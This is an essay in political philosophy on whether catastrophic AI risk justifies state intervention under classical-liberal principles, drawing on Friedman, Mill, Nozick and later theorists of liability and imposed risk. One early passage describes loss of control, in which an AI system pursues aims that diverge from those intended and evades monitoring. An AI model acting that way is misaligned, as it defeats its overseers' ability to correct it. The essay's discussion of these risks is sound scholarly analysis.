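# Whether catastrophic AI risk justifies state intervention on classical-liberal grounds

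## What classical liberals let the state do, and the question AI raises

Classical liberalism is the view that individual liberty has priority over other political aims, and that the state should therefore keep to a few functions such as courts, police, defence and some public goods. Classical liberals usually oppose regulating new technologies, including AI. Some make an exception for catastrophic risk, the chance that an advanced AI system causes a loss of life or property so large that those responsible could not pay for it. Others start from the same principles and think the exception is a mistake. The two groups disagree about when force is justified and about matters of fact, such as how likely the catastrophe is and how governments behave once they have new powers.

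### What each school allows the state

The economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, compared government to an umpire. He thought it should prevent people from coercing one another, enforce contracts, define property rights and supply a monetary framework. He also made it responsible for national defence, because citizens of the same country cannot each have a different amount. Finally, he allowed some government action against "neighborhood effects", his term for cases where one person's conduct affects others and it is not feasible to charge or compensate them for it. For example, he wrote that a man who pollutes a stream "is in effect forcing others to exchange good water ...".

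Friedman distrusted this argument even while using it, because people had invoked it for almost every intervention. He thought it could justify a city park, whose beneficiaries are hard to identify and charge, but not Yellowstone, where visitors can be charged at the entrance. He wanted to weigh each proposal's advantages against its disadvantages, always counting the threat to freedom as a disadvantage and giving it more weight the larger government had already grown.

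Other classical liberals allow the state a slightly larger role than Friedman's umpire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Libertarianism*, they may accept state provision of public goods generally and even limited tax-funded welfare. They stop there partly for moral reasons, because they dislike coercion, and partly for practical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, Adam Smith thought that governments rarely know enough to direct large numbers of people, and that officials tend to serve themselves and their business friends. Friedrich Hayek later developed the point about knowledge into a general argument against central planning.

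Minimal-state libertarians allow the state to provide police, courts and a military, but nothing more, not even public roads. Their best-known theorist is the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974. Nozick treated rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good would come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a case in which you may not kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three. A state under such constraints can defend its citizens but cannot take from some of them to benefit others.

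A state with minimal purposes may still need a large staff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on libertarianism notes that the apparatus Nozick's state needs to protect rights could be vast, depending on circumstances. If training a dangerous AI model violated people's rights, even a night-watchman state (the older name for the minimal state) might have to employ inspectors and computer scientists.

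Anarcho-capitalists would have no state. People would buy protection and arbitration from competing firms, as the economist Murray Rothbard proposed. This position rests on a claim that philosophers call moral parity, which holds that a public official has exactly the same rights and duties as a private person. A private security firm may not force strangers to pay for its services or shut down honest competitors, so anarcho-capitalists conclude that the state may not tax people or keep a monopoly on force. They do permit anyone to use force in defence of rights, so both you and a firm you hire may stop an attacker.

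None of the three schools objects to using force against people who are violating the rights of others. They disagree about who may use it and what else that party may do. If creating a danger of catastrophe wrongs the people exposed to it, all three have grounds for wanting someone to stop it. If it does not, classical liberals can still appeal to Friedman's neighbourhood effects, while the stricter schools have much less to appeal to.

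### Frontier AI and three routes to catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer biology questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill counts harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

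One route to such an incident is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, the policy writer Dean Ball has in mind cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, and he expects AI help with biological weapons to become a real problem soon.

AI can cause harm by accident when someone gives a system a legitimate task and it fails, perhaps by fabricating information or writing flawed code. Most such failures are small, but one in the software that runs an energy grid might be serious. AI agents leave people less time to step in because they act without waiting for approval.

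Loss of control occurs when an AI system's own actions cause harm that nobody directing it intended, and people have no clear way to regain control. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) break it into three conditions: the system pursues aims that diverge from what people intended, it can do serious harm, and it can evade monitoring. They multiply their scores for the three because they consider the risk high only when all are present. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. Huang and colleagues separate it from technical failure. Their division is more useful for a question about the state, because a loss of control may leave no owner who can switch the system off or whom the victims can sue, as there normally is after an accident.

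Loss of control is also the usual cause in accounts of existential risk, the extreme case of catastrophic risk in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Many people who take lesser catastrophes seriously, including Ball, do not believe in existential risk.

Some bleak futures would involve no theft or violence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, one commenter imagined AIs that gradually do every job better than humans and outbid them for every resource. The commenter wrote that libertarianism has no complaint against this, so opposing it requires a better theory. That may be right, but it is an argument against libertarian principles, and the question here is what those principles imply when the danger is death and destruction.

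### A factory and its dust

The post discussed there was by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he imagines a neighbour who opens a factory whose lead dust threatens your child's health. To add some invented figures, suppose the dust does $300,000 of harm a year to the families nearby, and a filter would cost the owner $100,000 a year.

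An owner who looks only at his own accounts will not buy the filter, because going without it saves him $100,000 and the $300,000 loss falls on his neighbours. That loss is a *negative externality*, a cost of his activity that falls on people who neither agreed to bear it nor are compensated for it.

A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the cost that an activity imposes on others. If the owner is taxed $300,000 a year for his dust, the filter costs him less than the tax. *Strict liability*, which courts enforce, is a duty to pay for the harm one causes even if one took reasonable care. An owner who expects to pay $300,000 in damages buys the filter for the same reason. The tax is due whether or not anyone has fallen ill yet, and officials have to estimate the harm. Damages are due only after the harm occurs, and the owner can pay no more than he has.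 If the dust did $30 million of harm and he was worth $2 million, he would be *judgment-proof*, meaning that he could not pay what a court could award and so would not be fully deterred by it.

Clean air in the street is a *public good*. Once the filter runs, no one can exclude a household from the benefit, and one family breathing the clean air leaves no less for the others. If the neighbours try to buy the filter themselves, each can hold back in the hope that the others will pay, and they may never buy it.

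### Five questions

To get from "AI could cause a catastrophe" to "the state may act", one has to answer several questions that people often run together.

AI raises the question of whether imposing a risk counts as harm, or as a violation of rights, before anything has gone wrong. The factory's dust is already in the child's lungs, but a developer who trains a dangerous model may never hurt anyone. If only completed injuries count, the state has to wait for one, which is too late when the injury is extinction. If every imposed risk counts, flying an aircraft over a house wrongs the people inside. Libertarians have faced a version of this problem with pollution too slight to matter. The philosopher Eric Mack answered that rights over one's own body must leave other people some "elbow room", or nobody could act at all. His answer doesn't settle how much room a developer of frontier AI should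 have.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil treats catastrophic AI risk as an externality, because developers create risks that they do not themselves bear. The natural remedy for an externality is to charge or restrain the people who cause it. If protection from the risk is instead treated as a public good, the usual remedy is for the state to tax everybody to supply it, as with an army. A minimal-state libertarian could well accept a charge on the developer as redress for a wrong but refuse the general tax. Scale adds a further difficulty. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* likens the risk to global pollution, where neighbours cannot bargain with the polluter and a single country's laws do not reach far enough.

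If payment or liability is enough, liberals have a remedy that leaves people free to build what they like so long as they cover the cost. Ball illustrates how liability could fall short with a hypothetical cyberattack that uses a model from the AI company Anthropic and does $5 trillion in damage. He puts the company's worth at $800 billion, so it would go bankrupt well before it paid in full, and it would lose no more if the damage were twice as great. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that past this point a company has no financial reason to care how much worse things could get, and proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have turned into catastrophes. Soares would rather have developers pay the people they endanger in advance, because no one could collect compensation after the end of the world.

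Whether the danger is large enough to act on is mostly an empirical question. We can't use a theory of liberty to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, only to decide how likely and how great a loss must be to justify intervention. Someone can consistently believe that risking everyone's life without their consent is a grave wrong and that AI companies are not doing this. Free-market writers still disagree about whether they are.

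Classical liberals also worry that the state might make matters worse. Friedman's usual example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up to protect the public from the railroads and which ended up protecting the railroads from trucks. With AI, one fear is that the state will neglect the risk. A homeowner mends a roof that will fail in ten years because the repair raises the price of the house today, but according to *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, politicians gain nothing comparable from looking ahead. Another fear is that the state will be too eager to take control. Ball thinks that the American national-security apparatus will try to keep frontier AI for itself once it understands what the technology is, and he calls that "the ultimate dystopia to avoid".

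### One label, several answers

The five questions do not matter equally to everyone. A classical liberal of Friedman's kind can leave the first unsettled, because a large enough neighbourhood effect gives the state a reason to act whether or not anyone's rights have been violated. A follower of Nozick would still need to know whose rights the developer is violating, even if AI risk is an enormous externality. An anarcho-capitalist may agree that the developer is an aggressor and that somebody should stop him, but deny that the state may do it.

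People with similar principles also reach different conclusions. Ball describes himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, and he opposes almost all AI regulation. Yet he wants the state to manage the risk of catastrophic misuse, which he considers a huge externality and a matter of national defence. He also expects the state to get involved anyway. He rejects pauses and bans, and would prefer to put private institutions between the government and the AI companies, partly to reduce the danger and partly to limit the government's involvement.

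Soares agrees with Ball about the externality but goes much further. He writes that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for the risk is "theft with extra steps", which a libertarian can say without giving up any principle. In a better world, he would let developers choose between paying for the risk and closing, but as things stand he asks governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown as a last resort, though he does not much expect it to work.

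One reader who replied to Soares on LessWrong argued that markets are good, courts should enforce a short and clear list of prohibitions, and government power tends to expand. Soares would hardly dispute these premises. The reader concluded from them that a hardline libertarian should be wary of apocalypse insurance, because it punishes people for harm that someone thinks they will cause, and whoever sets the premiums could use the same discretion against harmless activities. When another commenter called the insurance proposal underspecified, Soares replied that he was defending no particular scheme, only the claim that risking what belongs to others without the means to pay is an indirect, "probabilistic" kind of theft. A person can accept that claim, which bears on the first of the five questions, and still share the reader's worry about discretion, which bears on the last.

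## Mill's harm principle and restraint before any harm is done

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". This is the *harm principle*. Others may advise, argue with or avoid someone whose conduct concerns only himself, but they may not force him to change. H.L.A. Hart, Joel Feinberg and Joseph Raz later wrote their own versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, many people still regard the principle as the focus of debate about how far the law should reach.

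Under Mill's harm principle, the state clearly has a reason to punish someone who uses an AI system to kill people, but it is less clear what the state may do about a developer who has built something dangerous that hasn't hurt anybody yet.

### Probability of damage

Mill allowed interference before any harm had happened. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, he wrote that only "damage, or probability of damage" to the interests of others can justify interference. In chapter IV, he wrote that a "definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public, takes conduct out of "the province of liberty". For example, he thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though no one should be punished simply for being drunk.

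Mill contrasted a definite risk of damage with "merely contingent" injury, meaning the loss to society when someone neglects himself and becomes less useful, without breaching a duty or perceptibly hurting any other particular person. He thought a free society could tolerate that loss. The same tolerance doesn't extend to AI developers, because the risk they create falls on other people from the start. The future victims don't have to be identifiable, since Mill also counted risks to the public. But he never said how probable or well evidenced a risk must be to count as definite, so a sceptic about AI catastrophe can accept everything he wrote and still deny that this risk qualifies.

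Mill also warned that damage does not always justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination leaves the losers worse off, but Mill thought society should intervene only if he won by force, fraud or treachery. An illustrator who loses her clients to an image generator likewise suffers a real loss, but on Mill's view she has no right to have it prevented. He thought mankind was better off when people could compete undeterred by such losses, a reason that does not apply to a pandemic.

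### Sellers, buyers and free trade

Mill called trade "a social act" because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He concluded that society has jurisdiction, in principle, over the seller's conduct. He supported free trade because he thought competition made goods cheaper and better, not because he thought regulation violated the seller's liberty. He regarded all restraint as an evil in itself, but wrote that restrictions on trade "are wrong solely because they do not really produce the results" people want from them. He accepted in principle that the state could act against adulterated goods, impose sanitary precautions and make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs.

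Mill therefore gives AI companies weaker grounds for complaint than they might expect from a liberal. If the state requires a developer to guard its models against theft, the developer can object that the rule won't work or costs too much, but it can't rely on Mill to argue that the rule invades its freedom.

An AI developer's customers have a stronger objection on grounds of liberty than the developer does. Mill thought that measures designed to make a product hard to get raised a question of the buyer's liberty, and his examples were the prohibition of alcohol in Maine, China's ban on importing opium and restrictions on the sale of poisons. Keeping a frontier model off the market therefore needs a stronger defence than inspecting the laboratory that made it, because it denies the model to everyone with a harmless use for it.

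### The preventive power and its abuse

Mill counted taking precautions against crime before anyone commits it among the "undisputed functions of government". If somebody is evidently preparing a crime, an official or even a private person may step in. An anarcho-capitalist could accept this too. But Mill considered this power "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish, because people can describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some offence easier, "and fairly too".

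An official who wants to prevent poisonings needs only a plausible story about what someone might do, whereas a court that punishes a poisoner begins with evidence that someone has died. Such stories are easy to come up with. General-purpose AI is unusually exposed to this reasoning because a model that can help with nearly any task can help with nearly any crime.

Mill also thought the state should help prevent accidents. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge might hold, Mill would warn him and let him decide, because he is risking his own life. An AI developer who risks a catastrophe is risking everyone else's life too, so Mill's reason for letting the man decide does not apply to the developer, even while the danger remains uncertain.

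### Poisons and AI models

Mill discusses prevention most fully when he writes about the sale of poisons. He considers several measures the state might take, and each roughly resembles a proposal for frontier AI.

Mill first considered a ban, and argued that if people used poisons only for murder, the state would be right to prohibit making and selling them. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too. In *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, Ferzan (2013) reviews a book by the criminal-law theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch and discusses the similar "core function" test they propose for dangerous products. Cars pass the test because they have legitimate uses, but military flamethrowers fail it. An AI model that writes software and answers medical questions is clearly more like a car. A model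 trained only to design pathogens would be a harder case, because vaccine researchers might want it.

Mill accepted compulsory labels. He thought the state could make a seller mark a bottle as poison because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" what is in it. The nearest equivalent for AI is documentation, in which a company publishes what its model can do, how the company tested it and where it fails. Mill's reason applies to customers, but it applies less well to the other people a catastrophe would kill, who can't protect themselves by reading about a product they never bought. If the state requires disclosure for their sake, it has to rely on Mill's broader permission to regulate trade.

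Mill rejected a rule that every buyer of poison must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. Opponents of licensing could make the same objection to requiring developers to get permission before they release a model. But the certificate would have burdened every buyer, whereas a release permit would burden the developer once per model, and customers might notice only a delay or a higher price. If officials refused the permit, however, all the customers would lose the model at once, which is closer to the ban on selling poison that Mill also rejected.

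Mill's remarks on pubs are a better guide to licensing. He would let only people of "known or vouched-for respectability" sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and he would withdraw the licence of a landlord whose pub repeatedly caused disorder. He would not let the state limit the number of pubs to make drink harder to get, because he thought this treated working people "as children or savages". By analogy, the state could license AI developers according to how carefully they test and secure their models, but it could not withhold a model merely because officials thought the public would be better off without it.

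Mill recommended that sellers of poisons keep a register of buyers. He took from Jeremy Bentham the idea of "preappointed evidence", which is evidence the law has people create in advance in case of a later dispute, such as witnessed signatures on a contract. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact quality and quantity sold. He would also ask what the poison was for and write down the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a third person to be present. These rules would delay an honest buyer by only a few minutes but would make a poisoner easier to trace.

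An AI company could likewise check the identity of customers who want advanced help with virology or with breaking into computer systems, ask their purpose and keep a record. Most users would never encounter the procedure, because it would apply to only a few dangerous capabilities. But the records would be more intrusive than Mill's, since a log of someone's conversations with a model can reveal much more than a note that he bought arsenic.

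Mill also allowed special restrictions on people who had already shown they were dangerous. A man once convicted of violence while drunk could face a penalty merely for getting drunk again. The state could likewise impose heavier duties on a developer whose earlier model had done serious damage. This power is fairly modest because the developer's own record has to justify it, but it would not help prevent a first catastrophe.

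### When nobody is left to read the register

A register of poison sales deters a poisoner because he expects somebody to find the body, look up the sale and punish him. An AI company's records would deter many crimes in the same way. After a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, police could read the records and courts could try the attacker. But an attacker who expected to die would have little to fear from police or courts, and an engineered pandemic could also kill the investigators.

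The register is even less useful against loss of control. It might record an honest customer who gave an honest purpose, but it would not list the AI system that did the damage, because that system was not a buyer. If the result were human extinction, nobody would be left to consult even perfect records.

A dose of arsenic can be used only once, but if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone who downloads them can make more copies. The record of the first download is then little help in identifying who ends up with the model.

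These differences bear on Mill's warning that governments may abuse the power to prevent crime. He could be wary of prevention because his government could fall back on punishment. When a loss would leave nobody to punish, or nobody to do the punishing, the government can only act beforehand or not at all. It may still abuse the preventive power, and that risk must be weighed, but a liberal can no longer avoid it by waiting for the crime. This removes one of Mill's reasons for being content with a register, though it does not show that he would have approved of a ban on frontier AI.

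A language model also raises a difficulty because it supplies words. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a recent paper on how to interpret Mill, cites his footnote about people who argue that it is right to kill a tyrant. Mill would punish them for instigating a killing only if "an overt act has followed" and there was a probable connection between the act and the instigation. If a model's answers counted as opinions, the state would have to wait for the act. Instructions for making a nerve agent seem much closer to poison than to a view about tyrannicide, but much of what people ask a model about biology or chemistry falls somewhere between.

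### Dangerous conduct that hurts nobody

Mill's principle is less precise than it looks. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, point out that he first made preventing harm the *purpose* of coercion, and then, in the same paragraph, required that the *conduct* itself "must be calculated to produce evil to some one else". They separate these into two principles:

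- **The Harmful Conduct Principle:** the state has good reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully harms other people or creates a danger of harming them.
- **The Harm Prevention Principle:** the state has good reason to regulate conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, even if some of the conduct it regulates is harmless.

A driver goes round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. No car is coming, so he doesn't endanger anyone, but he has no way of knowing that. Duff and Marshall say he has still driven dangerously, because he took the risk, and the Harmful Conduct Principle covers him.

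A driver might be over the legal alcohol limit but have taken tests that show the drink does not impair her. She isn't taking an unreasonable risk with anyone's life, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish her. The Harm Prevention Principle still gives a reason to make her obey the limit, because a law that exempted everyone who felt able to drive safely would also exempt overconfident drivers.

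A developer who trains a powerful system without knowing whether anyone will be able to control it resembles the driver at the corner. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer acted dangerously even if the system turns out harmless. A developer who has excellent evidence that its model is safe, but skips a compulsory government test, resembles the driver who knows she can drive safely after drinking. Duties to register a model or keep logs are further removed from harm. The closest parallel in Duff and Marshall's account of driving is the rule that drivers must produce their licences on request. Failing to produce a licence hurts nobody, but the rule makes other driving rules easier to enforce.

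A liberal who accepts only the Harmful Conduct Principle can support punishing reckless developers but little else. Justifying most of what people mean by AI regulation requires the Harm Prevention Principle.

Duff and Marshall still think the state should punish only wrongdoing, so they have to explain what the safe driver did wrong. They argue that citizens have a duty to obey a rule if it prevents harm efficiently and its burdens are reasonable even for people who would have acted safely without it. On their view, someone who breaks such a rule wrongs his fellow citizens whether or not he endangers them. They say that any political theory other than anarchism allows for such a duty, which does not help persuade an anarcho-capitalist.

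Ferzan also thinks that a broad rule, even if it is the best that legislators can write, doesn't justify punishing someone we know to be an exception to its purpose. She asks why the racing driver Mario Andretti must keep to 55 miles an hour when he can safely go faster. She thinks a man who runs a red light at noon, with nobody in sight, does no wrong. She is less sure about an expert who drives at 100 miles an hour among other cars, since he may undermine the speed limit for everybody.

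That second case is probably the better comparison for frontier AI, where a few companies watch one another closely. If one of them ignored a testing rule and released its product first, its rivals would have a reason to ignore the rule too, even if the first company's model was safe.

Scholars dispute which of the principles Mill held. The philosopher Mark Tunick argues that Mill would interfere only with the immediate cause of a harm. His evidence includes Mill's testimony to a Royal Commission in 1870 against laws that subjected prostitutes, but not their clients, to medical examination. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* replies that Mill objected to singling the women out, and would have accepted examining both parties if either was examined. Mill also wanted tougher action against people who receive stolen goods, because without them there could be no professional thieves. On this reading,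 the state isn't barred from intervening against an AI company merely because someone else used its model to kill people.

### Gravity, probability and value

Even the Harm Prevention Principle gives the state only a reason to act, and there may be better reasons not to. Feinberg, who developed the harm principle into a detailed theory of criminal law in the 1980s, proposed a way to weigh these reasons. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that risks it, though people should tolerate more risk when the conduct is more valuable.

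Simester and von Hirsch turned this kind of reasoning into three steps, which Ferzan sets out in her review. Legislators first consider how grave and how likely the harm is. They then weigh that against the social value of the conduct and how much a prohibition would limit people's choices. Finally, they check whether the prohibition would infringe rights such as privacy or free expression, because such an infringement can rule it out regardless of the weighing.

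Suppose a hypothetical new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths, but will also save 300 lives by speeding up medical research. A ban would prevent the 100 expected deaths but give up the 300 lives, so it fails. A testing rule that halves the risk would prevent 50 expected deaths. If it delays the research enough to save 30 fewer lives, it still passes, unless it has some other defect, such as requiring officials to read everyone's conversations. An argument against banning a model is therefore not necessarily an argument against testing it.

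The method is more questionable when the possible harm is extinction. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far more than the model's benefits in the example. Whether such small probabilities should carry so much weight is part of the later dispute over the reality of the danger.

According to Harcourt's *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), Feinberg denied that anyone could write a manual with exact weights for every human interest, and left the comparison of interests to the legislator's "own fallible judgment". On alcohol, he acknowledged the deaths that drunk drivers cause but stressed the interests of the majority who drink without hurting anyone. Most AI users are like those harmless drinkers, but a misuse of AI could kill millions of people, far more than a drunk driver can.

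Simester and von Hirsch were themselves dissatisfied with the three steps, because they treat liberty as only one more factor to weigh, without specifying how much it should count. A follower of Nozick would object to weighing people's rights at all, and needs a separate account of when someone may impose a risk.

### Does the principle still rule anything out?

Harcourt complains that the harm principle no longer limits the state. He begins with Chicago, where neighbourhoods voted in the late 1990s to close their liquor stores and bars. Earlier temperance campaigners had appealed to morals, but these campaigners cited crime, property values and economic decline. Campaigners against pornography and public disorder had also shifted from morals to harm, and both sides of the argument over drug laws now claimed to be reducing harm. Liberals had once used the principle to reject restrictions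 on conduct that harmed nobody. Once everyone could point to some real harm, the principle ruled out almost no restrictions, and it offered no way to decide which harms were worse.

Harcourt wrote about enforcing morality, but his argument applies fairly easily to AI. People blame AI for lost jobs, higher electricity bills and damage to children's education, and each is a harm of some sort. If any harm is enough for the state to intervene, a liberal who invokes Mill to stop an engineered pandemic has also justified many other regulations. Ferzan thinks the problem now goes beyond moralists who borrow the language of harm, because many ordinary acts really do carry some risk of future harm. The principle therefore fails to limit intervention even when the people who invoke it are sincere.

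One reply is to require stricter proof of harm. Harcourt anticipated this and thought it would not be enough, because most human activities do some harm. He argued that Mill, Hart and Feinberg had always relied on other values to decide which harms mattered. For Mill, that value was human self-development.

Edwards gives a better reply in *Harm Principles*. He concedes that a principle requiring only that a law prevent *some* harm would be weak, since even a ban on picking daisies would prevent a few back injuries and allergic reactions. He therefore adds two conditions. The first is that there must be no morally better way to prevent the harm, all things considered. The second, which the daisy ban would fail, is that the harm the law does must not be out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

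Edwards counts the harms of the criminal law broadly, including the damage that prison does to families and the loss of harmless projects that people abandon because they come too close to something illegal. For example, a vague offence of "reckless AI development" could frighten researchers away from useful safety experiments. Edwards also suggests that harm officials inflict deliberately may count for more than harm they fail to prevent, so a law could prevent more harm than it causes and still be disproportionate.

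This does not fully answer Harcourt, since legislators need values from outside the harm principle to make these comparisons. But it does mean that a real harm is not enough to justify whatever law someone has proposed. Catastrophic AI risk, if it is real, meets the proportionality condition far more easily than most harms. The condition about alternatives is harder to meet. If compulsory insurance would reduce the danger as much as a ban on training large models, and leave people freer, the ban fails this condition, and anyone who defends it on Mill's grounds has to show why the insurance would not work.

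## Nozick on when people may be stopped from endangering others

Nozick's side constraints rule out deciding which risks to allow by adding up the lives saved and lost, so his followers need another rule about which risks people may impose on one another. Nozick (1974) looked for one in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and admitted that he had only partly found it.

Nozick imagined people without a state who hire agencies to protect them, and a loner who prefers to punish wrongdoers himself. If the loner decides who is guilty by an unreliable method, such as reading tea leaves, he may well punish an agency's innocent client. Nozick asked whether the agency has to wait until that happens before it can stop him. A libertarian faces much the same question about an AI developer who has not hurt anyone yet.

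### Why paying afterwards is not enough

Nozick calls an act that intrudes on another person's body or property without consent a *boundary crossing*. He thought it would be a bad rule to allow all such acts as long as the person responsible paid full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened.

One of his reasons is that compensation after the fact seems to divide the gains unfairly. Suppose a company wants to run a cable across your field. It would pay up to $10,000 for permission, and you would accept $4,000. If it has to ask first, you will probably settle somewhere in between. If it may lay the cable and compensate you afterwards, it pays $4,000 and keeps the whole $6,000 gain. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, replies that the law could fix this simply by making the company pay more.

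In his longest argument, Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in banning acts that people fear even when they expect compensation. If a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month on edge, even if you thought $2,000 was a fair price for a broken arm. Other people who knew that such attacks were legal would be nervous too, and the attacker would owe them nothing. But few people would be frightened by a warning that somebody might take their car for a while and pay for the inconvenience.

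The argument from fear is an unreliable basis for regulating AI. Nozick noted that an act may frighten nobody if its worst outcome is improbable enough, and he wondered whether people who grew up among random dangers would learn to tolerate them. If the public stopped worrying about AI, the argument would no longer apply, even if the danger had grown.

His two other reasons do not depend on how people feel. Money cannot compensate for some injuries, and someone who sincerely intends to pay compensation may be unable to afford it. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would raise both problems.

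Nozick didn't want to ban every boundary crossing without consent either, because people would then live in fear of punishment for accidents. Sometimes nobody can ask the victim beforehand, because he can't be reached or because nobody knows who he will be. Nozick was willing to permit some crossings with compensation when negotiation would cost too much, the benefits were great and the act did not cause fear. An AI developer could point out that it can't negotiate with eight billion people and that its model may do a great deal of good. But it would be unable to give anyone it killed the compensation it owed them.

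### A penny and a small chance of death

If an act only might harm someone, a theory of rights has to specify how probable the harm must be before the act violates his rights. Nozick considered a rule under which an act violates a person's rights if its expected harm to him (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) reaches some fixed amount.

But libertarians in the natural-rights tradition believe that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed amount can't be higher than a penny. Suppose we value a death at $10 million, and a car journey gives a pedestrian a 1-in-10-million chance of being killed. The expected harm to him is $1, a hundred times the limit, so the rule would forbid ordinary driving. A libertarian could permit the journey by raising the limit above $1, but then stealing a dollar would not violate anyone's rights.

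Suppose a developer's new model gives everyone alive the same 1-in-10-million chance of death. With eight billion people, that amounts to 800 expected deaths. By the penny rule, the developer and the motorist both act wrongly for the same reason, so the rule can't explain why anyone should stop the developer but not the motorist.

Nozick suspected it was a mistake to look for the line on the scale of probability. Some other consideration might place the line somewhere that did not seem arbitrary, but he thought nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

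Sauer (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, tried to derive a limit on imposed risk from the length of human life. He thought that a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000 from other people's activities was too high, and that 1 in 100,000 was too trivial to complain about. Between them is a grey area around 1 in 10,000, or roughly one in a million per year. He therefore proposed that courts should be able to stop anyone who imposes a yearly risk of death or serious injury of about 1 in 100,000 or more, and should leave alone anyone who imposes 1 in 10 million or less. Around one in a million, the parties should compromise. For example, a company that stores explosives near an office might have to buy a concrete box for the explosives, with the office paying part of the cost.

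Under Sauer's rule, the hypothetical developer would not be stopped if its 1-in-10-million risk was spread over a year. The economist James Johnston, commenting on the paper, pointed out that Sauer had left out the size of the damage. This omission matters little when only a few neighbours are in danger, but a great deal when the same small risk falls on everyone in the world.

### Three ways to treat a risky act

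Nozick set out three ways in which people might respond to an act that risks crossing someone's boundary:

1. They can forbid the act and punish whoever does it, even if he compensates his victims or harms no one.
2. They can permit it, provided that he compensates the people he actually harms.
3. They can permit it, provided that he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk.

People could convert the second arrangement into the third, or the third into the second. If the hypothetical developer paid everyone $1 for the risk, people could pool the $8 billion and give $10 million to the family of each of the 800 expected victims. If the developer instead had to pay only when it killed somebody, you could sell a company the right to collect the $10 million due to your estate if the developer killed you. The company would pay you at most $1, which you could spend while you were alive.

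These conversions assume that most people survive. If the 1-in-10-million risk is a risk of human extinction, no families will be left to collect compensation. A company wouldn't buy your right to compensation either, since it could never collect. The second option therefore can't work for extinction. Anyone who wants to permit the risk must pay everyone in advance, which Nozick thought was the fairest arrangement but enormously cumbersome.

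Nozick also discussed a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to a common pool of normal risks. I let you drive past my house if you let me drive past yours. Each of us accepts a small chance of death so that we can both pursue our own aims. Nozick objected that a child killed by a car has not yet had any comparable benefit from the bargain.

Frontier AI does not fit this pool well. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so almost everyone else would grant a permission they could never use. The developer might answer that people will get medicines and cheaper services in return. That may be a good bargain, but it differs from Fried's because the developer would be exchanging benefits for the right to endanger people, and would have to show that those people would accept the exchange.

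Another difficulty arises if ten developers each impose a risk too slight to worry anybody, but the total risk is alarming. Nozick thought that banning all ten would be stricter than necessary, but that no protection agency had the right to choose which of them could continue. An agency has only the rights that its clients transfer to it, and no client has a right to make that choice. The developers could agree to ration the risk, but each would prefer to stay out of the agreement while the others held back.

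Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argued that Nozick created this problem by treating each risky act as an isolated event between two people. In ordinary life everyone both creates and bears risks, so Rabinowitz thought a community needed public rules about who may do what, and probably a democratic way of choosing who writes them. He noted that a night-watchman state could adopt such rules without taking on any wider purposes. If he is right, a minimal state could cap the total risk from AI and divide the permitted amount among developers.

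### The epileptic driver and the dangerous factory

Nozick saw a case for stopping people from imposing risks when they have neither the money nor the insurance to pay for the harm they might do, because otherwise their victims could go uncompensated. But many of these people will never hurt anyone. An epileptic might drive all his life without an accident, and if others forbid him to drive, he loses a great deal in a society built around cars.

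Nozick's answer was the *principle of compensation*. People may forbid an act that is too risky, but they must compensate others for any disadvantage the ban causes. The people who are safer because the epileptic does not drive should help pay for his taxis.

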